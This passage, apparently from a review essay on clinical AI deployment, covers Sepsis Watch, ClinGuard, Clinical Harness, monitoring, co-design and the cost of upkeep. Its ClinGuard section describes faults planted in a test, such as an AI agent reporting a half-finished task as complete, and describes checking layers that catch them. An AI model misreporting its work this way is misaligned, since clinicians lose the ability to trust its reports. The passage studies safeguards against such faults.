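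The architecture can in turn keep the safety case up to date. The accuracy claim rests on a silent trial that used the old image processing, so the upgrade undermines it, and the hospital finds out through monitoring. A safety case that nobody revisits can be dangerous. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found serious errors in its safety case and a widespread assumption among those responsible that the aircraft was safe anyway.

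Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in Clinical AI*, start from trust instead of safety. They argue from published studies that researchers focus too much on one clinician trying one prototype. They want research to cover a system's whole life: before development, during development, while developers gather evidence, during use and after deployment.

Each stage can affect trust in ways that an explanation on a screen cannot. Pathologists asked whose diagnoses a system had learned from, much as they might ask where a colleague had trained. A respected clinician who champions a system can persuade others to try it. Among radiologists who used BoneXpert, software that rates bone age, 48% said its automatic rejection of unsuitable X-rays was important for building trust.

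Browne and colleagues also give more weight to personal relationships than Procter and colleagues do in their list of elements. They cite a paper on Duke's sepsis system, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), *The Human Body is a Black Box*, for the view that "trust in a technology is rooted in relationships". But their stages mainly show when trust can rise or fall. A hospital could use them to see when to involve clinicians, but would still need to work out which records from the earlier stages an auditor will need.

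### Sepsis Watch as a whole

Sepsis Watch, the Duke system whose label appeared earlier, is the best-described real attempt to build these elements as one system. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that clinicians proposed it in 2015, after earlier alerts had exhausted staff without improving outcomes. It went live on 5 November 2018.

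One rapid response nurse per shift carried a tablet that listed emergency patients who had sepsis or were at high risk of it, and phoned the doctor responsible for each patient. Only the doctor could confirm that a patient needed treatment. The application then tracked the steps due within three and six hours, and the nurse followed up on any that were late.

The team agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and took this into account when it chose the software's alert threshold. It tested the system silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. A vendor that set the threshold from accuracy figures alone could easily have produced more alerts than staff could answer.

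A committee of nurses, doctors and managers received weekly reports and approved changes. At first the nurse phoned a colleague who managed arrivals and was supposed to pass the message on. The team found that this did not work well, so the nurse began to call the patient's bedside nurse instead. The developers also built a page that tracked the model's inputs and outputs daily.

Documentation consisted of the label, a one-page handout and training. The team described the system as a tool and avoided the words "artificial intelligence" in all its presentations. This may have eased adoption, but it also withheld a description that some staff might have wanted.

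The Duke team gave explanations low priority. Sepsis has many causes and doctors treat most of them in much the same way, so clinical leaders preferred more accurate alerts to more intelligible ones. This left nurses to answer doctors who asked why the system had flagged a patient. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* quotes one nurse, Dina Sarro: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses developed ways to make the warnings acceptable. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work and say that organisations often fail to see or value it. Duke had in effect removed explanation from the system, and the nurses' work made up for its absence.

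The system had only parts of a biography. Nurses could write comments of up to 200 characters about each patient, but Sendak and colleagues do not describe a searchable record of past alerts and outcomes. They found that individual cases persuaded front-line clinicians more than statistics did, and they planned reports on single patients for the staff involved. This finding supports Procter and colleagues' view that staff learn about a system through cases.

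The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting the students and trainee doctors who helped. Some of this work only had to be done once, since Duke has reused the infrastructure for later projects. A small hospital would struggle to find that much staff time.

The results are promising but hard to interpret. US hospitals report whether sepsis patients receive a set of recommended treatment steps, known as a bundle, on time. According to *Sepsis Watch*, an account from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), compliance with the three-hour bundle doubled during the six-month pilot compared with the average for the previous two years. Before the launch, 50.9% of patients in Sendak and colleagues' paper received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Doubling that would exceed 100%, so the two sources must use different measures.

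The registered trial could not separate the system's effects from those of other changes at the hospital either. Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists 32,003 patients in a single group, with no one randomly assigned to ordinary care. The team chose a before-and-after comparison partly because nurses trained on the system might also have treated the comparison patients differently. Better compliance with the sepsis bundle may also help patients less than it suggests. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research and found no moderate- or high-quality evidence that following the bundle reduces deaths.

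It is also unclear which part of Sepsis Watch raised compliance. A nurse who tracks the time and follows up on late antibiotics could raise it even if the prediction model were mediocre. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* makes this plausible. The trial randomly assigned 1,377 patients with suspected sepsis, whose care was at risk of falling behind, to have their clinicians paged or not. With paging, 22.7% of patients received the full bundle of sepsis care, compared with 17.1% without it. Deaths were similar in the two groups, but the trial was too small to settle whether paging affects mortality.

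Duke has since extended the system to two of its community hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model at Summa Health, on data from 205,005 visits to four emergency departments, a figure given by *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Such a test shows how well the model predicts sepsis elsewhere, but another hospital would still need its own nurses, committee and working relationships.

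### Three designs from 2026

Three proposals from 2026 design the whole system in advance. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, describe software that controls when other AI tools may run. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a checking layer for AI agents that arrange care. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, the source of the staged-autonomy framework, sets out how an AI system might earn permission to do more.

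| Proposal | Main mechanism | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical Harness | Blocks a tool whenever a case falls outside its validated limits | Nothing yet |
| ClinGuard | Approves, returns, blocks or escalates each action an AI agent proposes | Hospital records and synthetic patients, with planted faults |
| Staged-autonomy framework | Three levels of permission, from raising alerts to limited action | Nothing yet |

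Clinical Harness gives every tool a card that records its inputs, limits, evidence and known failures, much like a model card, but software reads this card before each use. In the proposal's osteoporosis care example, which has nine tools, the CT screening tool would not run if the scan settings fell outside the range its developers had validated. Three other layers hold the register of tools, direct the order in which they run and log what happened.

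Such a rule could have stopped the scanner fault at the first scan, before any false alarm. But it would work only if the upgrade changed a setting that the scanner records, and only if the card listed the tested settings correctly. Incomplete documentation from a vendor would therefore weaken this protection. Xu, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot make an unvalidated model safe, and propose a silent period followed by a prospective study.

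ClinGuard is for work such as finding a discharged patient a place in a nursing facility. A language model drafts the referral, and separate software checks it against fixed rules before anything leaves the hospital. Because the rules are separate, the hospital can replace the language model without rewriting them. The software records each decision in a ledger where every entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so the codes no longer match if someone later alters an entry. If errors or delays build up, a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces what the AI may do alone.

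The researchers planted five kinds of fault in 300 draft referrals, such as an invented policy number or a half-finished task reported as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in referrals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of the 500 in referrals based on real hospital records. The checks themselves took about a tenth of a second.

These are good results for a prototype, but the researchers derived the planted faults from the system's own rules, so they were faults it was built to catch. ClinGuard approved none of the referrals in the test, even those without a planted fault, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the test doesn't show whether it would let sound referrals through. Wu, Nagori and colleagues don't claim that it helps patients, and they plan a trial at Duke in which discharge units would adopt it in random order.

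The staged-autonomy framework combines fixed clinical rules with an AI assistant. Cheaper language models sort the cases, stronger ones examine the doubtful ones, and people review what remains. The AI begins by raising alerts, may later recommend actions, and finally may take a few defined actions under supervision. The framework lists 16 indicators, including the share of outputs that human reviewers change, but sets no values for any of them, so a hospital could not tell when the AI was ready for the next level. Utah's acne pilot is cruder but does set a value, 95% agreement with physicians.

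### Testing the whole against its parts

No published study appears to have compared a whole trust architecture with its parts. Sepsis researchers usually evaluate a complete package. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that after two emergency departments introduced a prediction model, sepsis bundle compliance rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses reported telling a doctor about the alert, which they did in about 55% of cases. Telling the doctor may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have called about the patients who looked sickest.

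Comparing whole systems reveals little about what each element contributes. The Johns Hopkins system TREWS, unlike Sepsis Watch, lists reasons for each alert, and Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* reports that staff evaluated 89% of its alerts. But the hospitals, software and working arrangements also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether listing reasons led staff to evaluate more alerts. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reviewed studies of such deployments from 2010 to May 2025 and found them too varied to combine.

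The paging trial shows that researchers can randomise one component. To test whether components depend on one another, they need a factorial design, in which each hospital gets one component, the other, both or neither. Suppose the components are monitoring charts and an owner with authority to switch the tool off, and the outcome is the share of faults fixed within two weeks. The invented results below illustrate what the dependency argument predicts.

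| | No owner with authority | Owner with authority |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring charts | 10% | 15% |
| Monitoring charts | 15% | 60% |

Each component adds five points alone, so if their effects simply added up, both together would reach 20%. The extra 40 points are the interaction:

(60 − 15) − (15 − 10) = 40

If real hospitals with both components reached only 20%, the components would just be two separate good practices. Measuring an interaction between them takes about four times as many hospitals as measuring the effect of one component with the same precision.

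Real faults are also rare and hard to compare, so researchers could plant faults instead, as in ClinGuard. They could alter a copy of the data that feeds the monitoring charts, leave the clinicians' screens untouched, and count the days until someone acts. Because the tool would still be working, a coordinator would have to step in before its owner switched it off. This would test monitoring and governance with fairly few resources, but it would not show how clinicians respond to wrong outputs.

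Another objection is that almost any result can be made to fit the idea afterwards. If a tool fails, a supporter can point to a missing element, as Procter and colleagues did when they partly blamed the old mammography tool's failure on its lack of explanations. If a tool succeeds without explanations, as in the Swedish screening trial, a supporter can count the marks, the protocol and the consensus meetings as accounts. Both readings may be correct, but the idea would not have predicted either result.

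Supporters can answer this by defining in advance what counts as having each element, and by predicting which fault its absence would let through and for how long. Two such predictions follow from the scanner example. Without an owner, staff should notice the false alarms as quickly as before but fix them much later. Without heat maps, detection should take no longer. A trial with planted faults could prove either prediction wrong.

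Adding elements can also lead each person to take less care. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would catch 96%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 55%, together they catch just under 80%, so the hospital pays for two reviewers and gets a slightly worse result than with one. People in committees and vendors' support teams may relax in the same way.

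Naming one owner for each tool makes clear who must act on a finding, but it does not stop other people from becoming less careful. ClinGuard's design partly addresses this with an alarm that prompts a review if the checking software starts to approve everything, since the checks may have stopped working. A hospital could similarly check its human reviewers by planting known errors among their cases and measuring how many each person catches. If a second reviewer catches almost no additional errors, the hospital could drop that review and give the first reviewer more time.

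## What the socio-technical view implies for design

On the socio-technical view, designers should design how staff, records and software work together, rather than the software alone. A hospital that introduces an AI system has to plan this arrangement, because a second reviewer adds little if the first becomes less careful.

Good software can fail when the work around it is badly planned. *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (Zając, 2024) describes a system meant to help emergency doctors decide whether to admit patients with heart problems. The system relied on data that became available only after the doctors had decided. In Thai clinics that introduced AI screening for diabetic eye disease, the software could not assess about a fifth of the images, partly because the clinics' facilities differed from those where developers had built it. According to *Planning an artificial intelligence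 diabetic retinopathy screening program*, nurses there already felt overburdened and feared that the screening would add to their work. A more accurate algorithm would not have settled who should retake a poor image, or what to do with the patient if the second attempt also failed.

### Accounts for different readers

People shape what they say for whoever is listening, which the sociologist Harvey Sacks called recipient design. Procter and colleagues want designers to do the same with the accounts that accompany AI outputs. Suppose screening software scores a mammogram 9 out of 10 and marks one spot, and a biopsy finds cancer. Four kinds of reader would need different things from an account of this case.

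| Reader | What the reader has to do | A suitable account |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Decide whether to recall the woman | The mark on the image, and how often marks of that kind in that part of the breast were right |
| Team meeting | Agree on treatment | A sentence from the radiologist, with the image on the shared screen |
| Auditor | Check the software and its use | Software version, threshold, time of display, the radiologist's decision and the outcome |
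| Patient | Understand the decision and question it | A plain statement of what the software did, who decided, and whom she can ask |

All four accounts should come from the same entry in the system biography. Otherwise a patient might hear that a radiologist had checked the mark when the log shows that nobody opened it.

The first row follows from how readers reasoned about the old mammography tool. One reader dismissed marks along the edge of the film because marks there were often wrong, so Procter and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy by type of feature and region of the breast. A hospital that divided 300 cancers among six regions and three types of feature would have an average of about 17 in each group, so it would probably need other hospitals' figures too.

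They also suggest offering several kinds of explanation that users can work through in turn. This is riskier, because more detail lowered accuracy in one breast cancer study described earlier, and a radiologist with four explanations to choose from may stop at the one that agrees with her. A safer design would show one standard explanation, offer the others on request, and log which ones she opened.

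Hospitals have given the least thought to what they tell patients. In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025). Four planned to inform patients through posters, leaflets or the media, two had no plans to tell them, and one would tell only those who asked. No formal rule required disclosure, but patients could find out that AI was involved by reading their records.

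The design also has to settle when staff see the AI's output. In the English programme, staff were to look at the AI's reading only after completing their own. One network also sorted scans into "critical", "high" and "standard". If software does the sorting, a radiologist who opens a scan marked "critical" already knows part of the software's assessment. A hospital can't have both a fully independent first reading and a queue ordered by AI, so it has to decide which matters more for each type of scan. Speed probably matters more for a collapsed lung, and independence for a faint shadow that might be an early cancer.

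### One patient in a breast cancer meeting

In a team meeting, the conversation determines what people look at. Procter and colleagues saw staff bring up an image or record as someone mentioned it, then use it to explain their point. An AI result that appeared unprompted would interrupt this order. The design below is an untested illustration with an invented patient.

Hospitals can already buy software that grades breast cancers and counts dividing cells, but no single tool covers every element of a pathology report, according to *World Health Organization classification of tumours of the breast 6th edition 2026*. Suppose a woman has a 1.5 cm tumour that has not reached her lymph nodes, and the pathologist judges it grade 2 but the software judges it grade 3.

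The disagreement over grade matters because it changes her prognostic group. The Nottingham Prognostic Index adds 0.2 times the tumour size in centimetres, the grade, and a lymph node score from 1 to 3. With grade 2 she scores 0.3 + 2 + 1 = 3.3, which puts her in the group with a good outlook. Grade 3 raises her score to 4.3, above the usual cut-off of 3.4, and puts her in the moderate group.

| Moment | Who speaks | On the shared screen | What staff write down |
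|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | Nobody: the pathologist works alone | Nothing | Her grade, then the software's grade and version, and her reason for disagreeing |
| History | The responsible clinician | A summary of the case, with no AI output | Nothing new |
| Imaging | The radiologist | The mammogram, with the software's mark if she wants to point to it | Tumour size |
| Pathology | The pathologist | The slide, with the cells that the software counted as dividing | Both grades |
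| Questions | Anyone | The index with each grade, and the results of 20 similar disagreements | Any new information |
| Decision | The responsible clinician | The meeting record | "Grade uncertain, second pathologist to review by Friday" |
| After the meeting | The second pathologist, who has seen neither grade | Nothing | The agreed grade, in the patient's record and the system biography |

The pathologist presents the software's grade, so the same people speak at the meeting as before, and someone who can read the slide is there to answer questions. She might say that the software counted some dying cells as dividing. If the software's grade went into the index automatically, staff would see a score of 4.3 without knowing that the pathologist disagreed.

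Suppose that in the 20 earlier disagreements, a second pathologist agreed with the software 11 times. The true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so the team can't settle this case from the record and asks for another opinion. The breast care nurse, who heard the discussion, can then tell the patient why her result needs a second look.

The team would discuss the software's result only when it disagreed with the pathologist's. In a meeting covering 30 patients, spending a minute on every result would add half an hour, while discussing only the disagreements would add five minutes if they arose for one patient in six. This approach misses cases where the pathologist and the software make the same mistake, so a second pathologist should also review a few randomly chosen cases on which they agreed.

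A hospital could rehearse the routine with ten past patients, including some whom the software graded wrongly, and count how often anyone questioned the wrong grades. If only the pathologists did, the display would not be working for the nurses and surgeons.

### Designing with the staff

The people in the meeting are likely to spot problems that an outside designer would miss, such as a screen that nurses can't read from their seats. Procter and colleagues therefore plan to develop accounts with their users, and expect routines to keep changing as people learn. In *(De)troubling transparency*, Winter and Carusi (2022) followed the development of one clinical AI application and found that developers, clinicians and biomedical scientists worked out together how transparent it needed to be.

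Zając studied a project to build chest X-ray software for radiologists in Denmark and Kenya. Denmark has one radiologist for about 12,000 people and Kenya one for about 265,000. The research covered four Danish and five Kenyan sites, from clinics with a single radiologist to a hospital with more than 100. It included 67 hours of observation and 19 sessions in which 13 radiologists tried versions of a prototype.

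Almost no one at these sites used AI in routine work. Zając asked radiologists during their work what would help, and they suggested several things besides a second opinion.

- Software could measure the heart against the chest and compare a film with earlier ones.
- It could check a finished report against the image and alert the radiologist only if something seemed to be missing.
- It could flag emergencies that the referring doctor had not suspected.
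- It could send normal-looking films to junior radiologists and the rest to senior ones, but only when there was a backlog, so that juniors still learned from difficult cases.

They also wanted control over which findings the software looked for, how readily it flagged each one, and how it marked the image. An arrow or a box suits a small nodule but can confuse people when the abnormality is spread across the lung.

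Co-design also takes participants' time. To create training data, the team first asked radiologists to mark the location of every finding. Some crucial participants found this too tedious, so the team dropped the task to keep them. This left the software with less data for learning where findings were, which it needs to know to place an arrow or a box.

The prototype used stored, anonymised images, and the wider project had not adopted the results when Zając finished the research in February 2024. The study is good evidence of what radiologists want and why, but it can't show that patients would benefit.

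### When the clinic changes to suit the software

Hospitals sometimes change their work to suit AI they don't yet have. Carboni (2024), in *Broken glass in the clinic*, calls this "glass-breaking", after engineers who smashed windows to record sounds for an AI system that detects burglaries. The research consisted of three ethnographies of three months each, in pathology, intensive care and acute psychiatry.

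The pathology department was replacing glass slides with digital images, largely to prepare for AI-assisted diagnosis. Pathologists rarely made diagnoses from the images because they considered the quality too poor. The switch disrupted their work, and the benefit depended on software that might come later. Digital slides have other uses, such as remote reporting and retrieving old cases for team meetings, so the investment need not be wasted. But when a hospital assesses a future AI system, it should include the extra work staff do to prepare for it.

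In two intensive care units, managers hoped that a dashboard would ease staff shortages by directing nurses' attention where it was needed. Carboni objects that nurses can't simply switch their attention from bed to bed, because they keep patients stable and the data about them reliable at the same time, partly through touch and familiarity. A dashboard that moves a nurse away from a patient who looks stable may therefore weaken the data it relies on.

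The psychiatric study followed a pilot in two clinics of an algorithm that predicted violence by patients so that staff could step in before it occurred. As with the sepsis alerts, a successful warning can look like a false alarm because no violence follows.

Carboni chose settings where AI was absent or at an early stage, so these cases show how preparing for AI can affect a clinic, not how mature systems perform. They suggest asking in any design meeting who has to change their work and whether those people benefit.

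### The work after launch

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, looked for this kind of burden in reports on 12 deployments of AI for tasks such as documentation and scheduling. Much of the continuing work was checking and correcting. At one US health system, clinicians made 1,804 word-level edits to 200 AI-drafted consultation notes, about nine per note. In England, users of stand-alone note-taking software copied text into patient records by hand, and some changed how they spoke so that the software would capture their reasoning.

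Monitoring takes time too, but it can help staff find and fix problems. At UW Health in Wisconsin, the accuracy of diagnosis codes in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. Staff who were tracking the system noticed, redesigned the template and retrained users. El Arab and colleagues also describe teams that responded to monitoring by changing how cases reached the software, or by replacing the model. A monitoring budget is incomplete unless it also covers time for repairs.

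Not every deployment added work. In a German eye department, senior doctors still reviewed AI-assisted documents, and over 12 months documentation became more efficient without a significant rise in the need for revisions. Wang and Wang chose reports that described continuing work, so their review can't show how often AI adds work overall. It also excludes diagnostic software, for which the balance between work added and work saved may differ.

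An AI tool that saves staff time may not reduce a hospital's spending. A tool for nursing handovers in three Taiwanese hospitals saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month and cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month to run, or at most about $5 per hour saved. The time saved equals the hours of roughly three to six full-time nurses, but it consists of minutes spread over many shifts, so the hospitals could not simply remove three posts. The hospitals would benefit if nurses spent the time with patients or worked less overtime.

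A simple calculation shows when upkeep consumes the savings. Suppose software saves s minutes per scan, checking its output takes c minutes, and upkeep takes U minutes a month. The hospital saves time only if it reads more than

U / (s − c)

scans a month. If the software saves one minute, checking takes 20 seconds and upkeep takes 20 hours, the break-even point is 1,200 / (1 − 1/3) = 1,800 scans. A hospital with 5,000 scans a month would gain about 36 hours, and one with 1,000 would lose about nine. These figures are invented, and a tool that finds more cancers may be worth having even if it costs time. But a hospital that leaves out U will expect savings at any size.

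Someone also has to be responsible for monitoring and maintaining the AI. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found that health systems define this work poorly, perform it inconsistently and undervalue it. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, radiologists generally wanted vendors and hospitals to share the responsibility. One said that vendors should not be left to "mark their own homework". Two thought vendors should compensate hospitals for feedback, such as with a discount or paid research time. That seems fair, because the vendor can use the feedback to improve a product it sells elsewhere, but a discount should not depend on the feedback being favourable.

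### Fieldwork and reusable patterns

The computer scientist Paul Dourish argued in 2006 that ethnography helps designers see how people and technology shape each other, and that using it to produce lists of requirements misunderstands it. Turning each study into rules for the next hospital would repeat that mistake, though it is tempting because this kind of fieldwork is slow and expensive. Procter and colleagues agree with Dourish, and say that their studies offer no simple technical implications for design. They still want to build a toolkit of design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of recurring situations. A pattern might cover team meetings or the reading of medical images.

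The two positions are compatible if a pattern contains the same questions for every site and local staff answer them. A pattern for team meetings could require designers to find out who will present an AI output, who can challenge it, and where staff will record the challenge. The presenter might be the pathologist at one hospital and the surgeon at another.

In Zając's research, radiologists at all nine sites went through the same three stages of choosing a film, interpreting it and reporting on it. Working conditions differed more between types of clinic than between Denmark and Kenya. A design pattern for reading chest X-rays could therefore fit both countries, but a specialised hospital and a one-radiologist clinic would need different settings.

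Some needs found in one setting do recur in others. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes fieldwork showing that researchers in brain implant trials needed plans for what happens to patients when a trial ends. Ordinary software needs exit plans too. A government hospital in South-East Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025 because few people used it and it overlapped with other systems. Wang and Wang recommend agreeing in advance on data export, record keeping, a fallback and funding for the transition.

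### Local settings and regulated products

Adapting software to each clinic conflicts with the way regulators approve it. Regulators wrote traditional device rules for fairly stable products, but AI systems may change through updates and local recalibration (*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*). *Redefining intelligence*, based on fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, describes staff and algorithms adjusting to each other so continuously that it becomes hard to tell what each contributed to a decision. An auditor needs that information to explain why a cancer was missed.

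The radiologists in Zając's study wanted to set a threshold for each finding. With ten findings and three thresholds for each, there are 59,049 combinations, and no hospital could test them all. Testing each finding separately would take only 30 tests, but would not show how many alerts a radiologist would face in total. If every radiologist chose her own settings, the same film could trigger an alert for one and not for another.

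One compromise is to divide control by risk. The maker would validate a range of thresholds and ask the regulator to approve it. The hospital's AI committee would use local data to choose one threshold within that range for each type of clinic. Radiologists could change how the software marks a finding, for instance with an arrow instead of a box, but not whether it flags one. They would have less control than they asked for, but the hospital's test results would stay valid for everyone who uses the software.

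### What small hospitals could share

AI upkeep is the greatest burden for hospitals with few patients and few technical staff. The World Economic Forum's *Trust in healthcare AI can't just be designed* cites a 2025 journal article that found monitoring and retraining were rapidly becoming a major operating cost, and warns of a widening gap between well-resourced centres and smaller hospitals.

Sharing upkeep between hospitals can turn a net loss of time into a gain. In the earlier example, the hospital with 1,000 scans a month lost nine hours. If ten such hospitals shared the 20 hours of upkeep and each added three hours of local work, each would gain about six hours a month. Like hospitals in a registry, they would also notice a drop in accuracy sooner.

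The English chest-imaging programme shows how hard sharing is. Networks shared expertise and example documents, and chose products together. But they had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. Some networks appointed a lead trust to sign, while in others every trust signed its own contract. Trusts had different image-storage systems, so engineers often had to connect the software separately at each trust. Many trusts also refused safety and data-protection forms that did not follow their own templates.

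The programme expected trusts to sign contracts by November 2023, but in the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, they signed between March and September 2024. By June 2025 the software was running in 43 of the 66 participating trusts. Progress was easier where trusts had dedicated project managers, and one network that had already standardised its IT could develop one set of codes for urgent scans for all its trusts. Another network used the programme to move its trusts to a common image-storage system, which delayed the AI but may make later tools easier to install. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out plans for a further evaluation of what the software costs and whether it is worth the money.

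Small hospitals would therefore gain most from sharing services if they first agreed on common systems and forms. A regional team could then run silent trials, monitor performance, negotiate with vendors and train one or two "super users" at each site, who would train their colleagues. Eight of the English networks trained staff this way. Wang and Wang caution that sharing moves work to a regional body whose capacity researchers have rarely measured, so its funding and duties need to be explicit.

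Some work has to stay in the hospital, because the regional team can see that alerts have doubled, but only local staff can see that night nurses have stopped reading them. Each site needs someone who can switch the tool off, a way for staff to report odd results, and a routine for working without it. A hospital that can't provide these, even with regional help, is probably better off without the tool.
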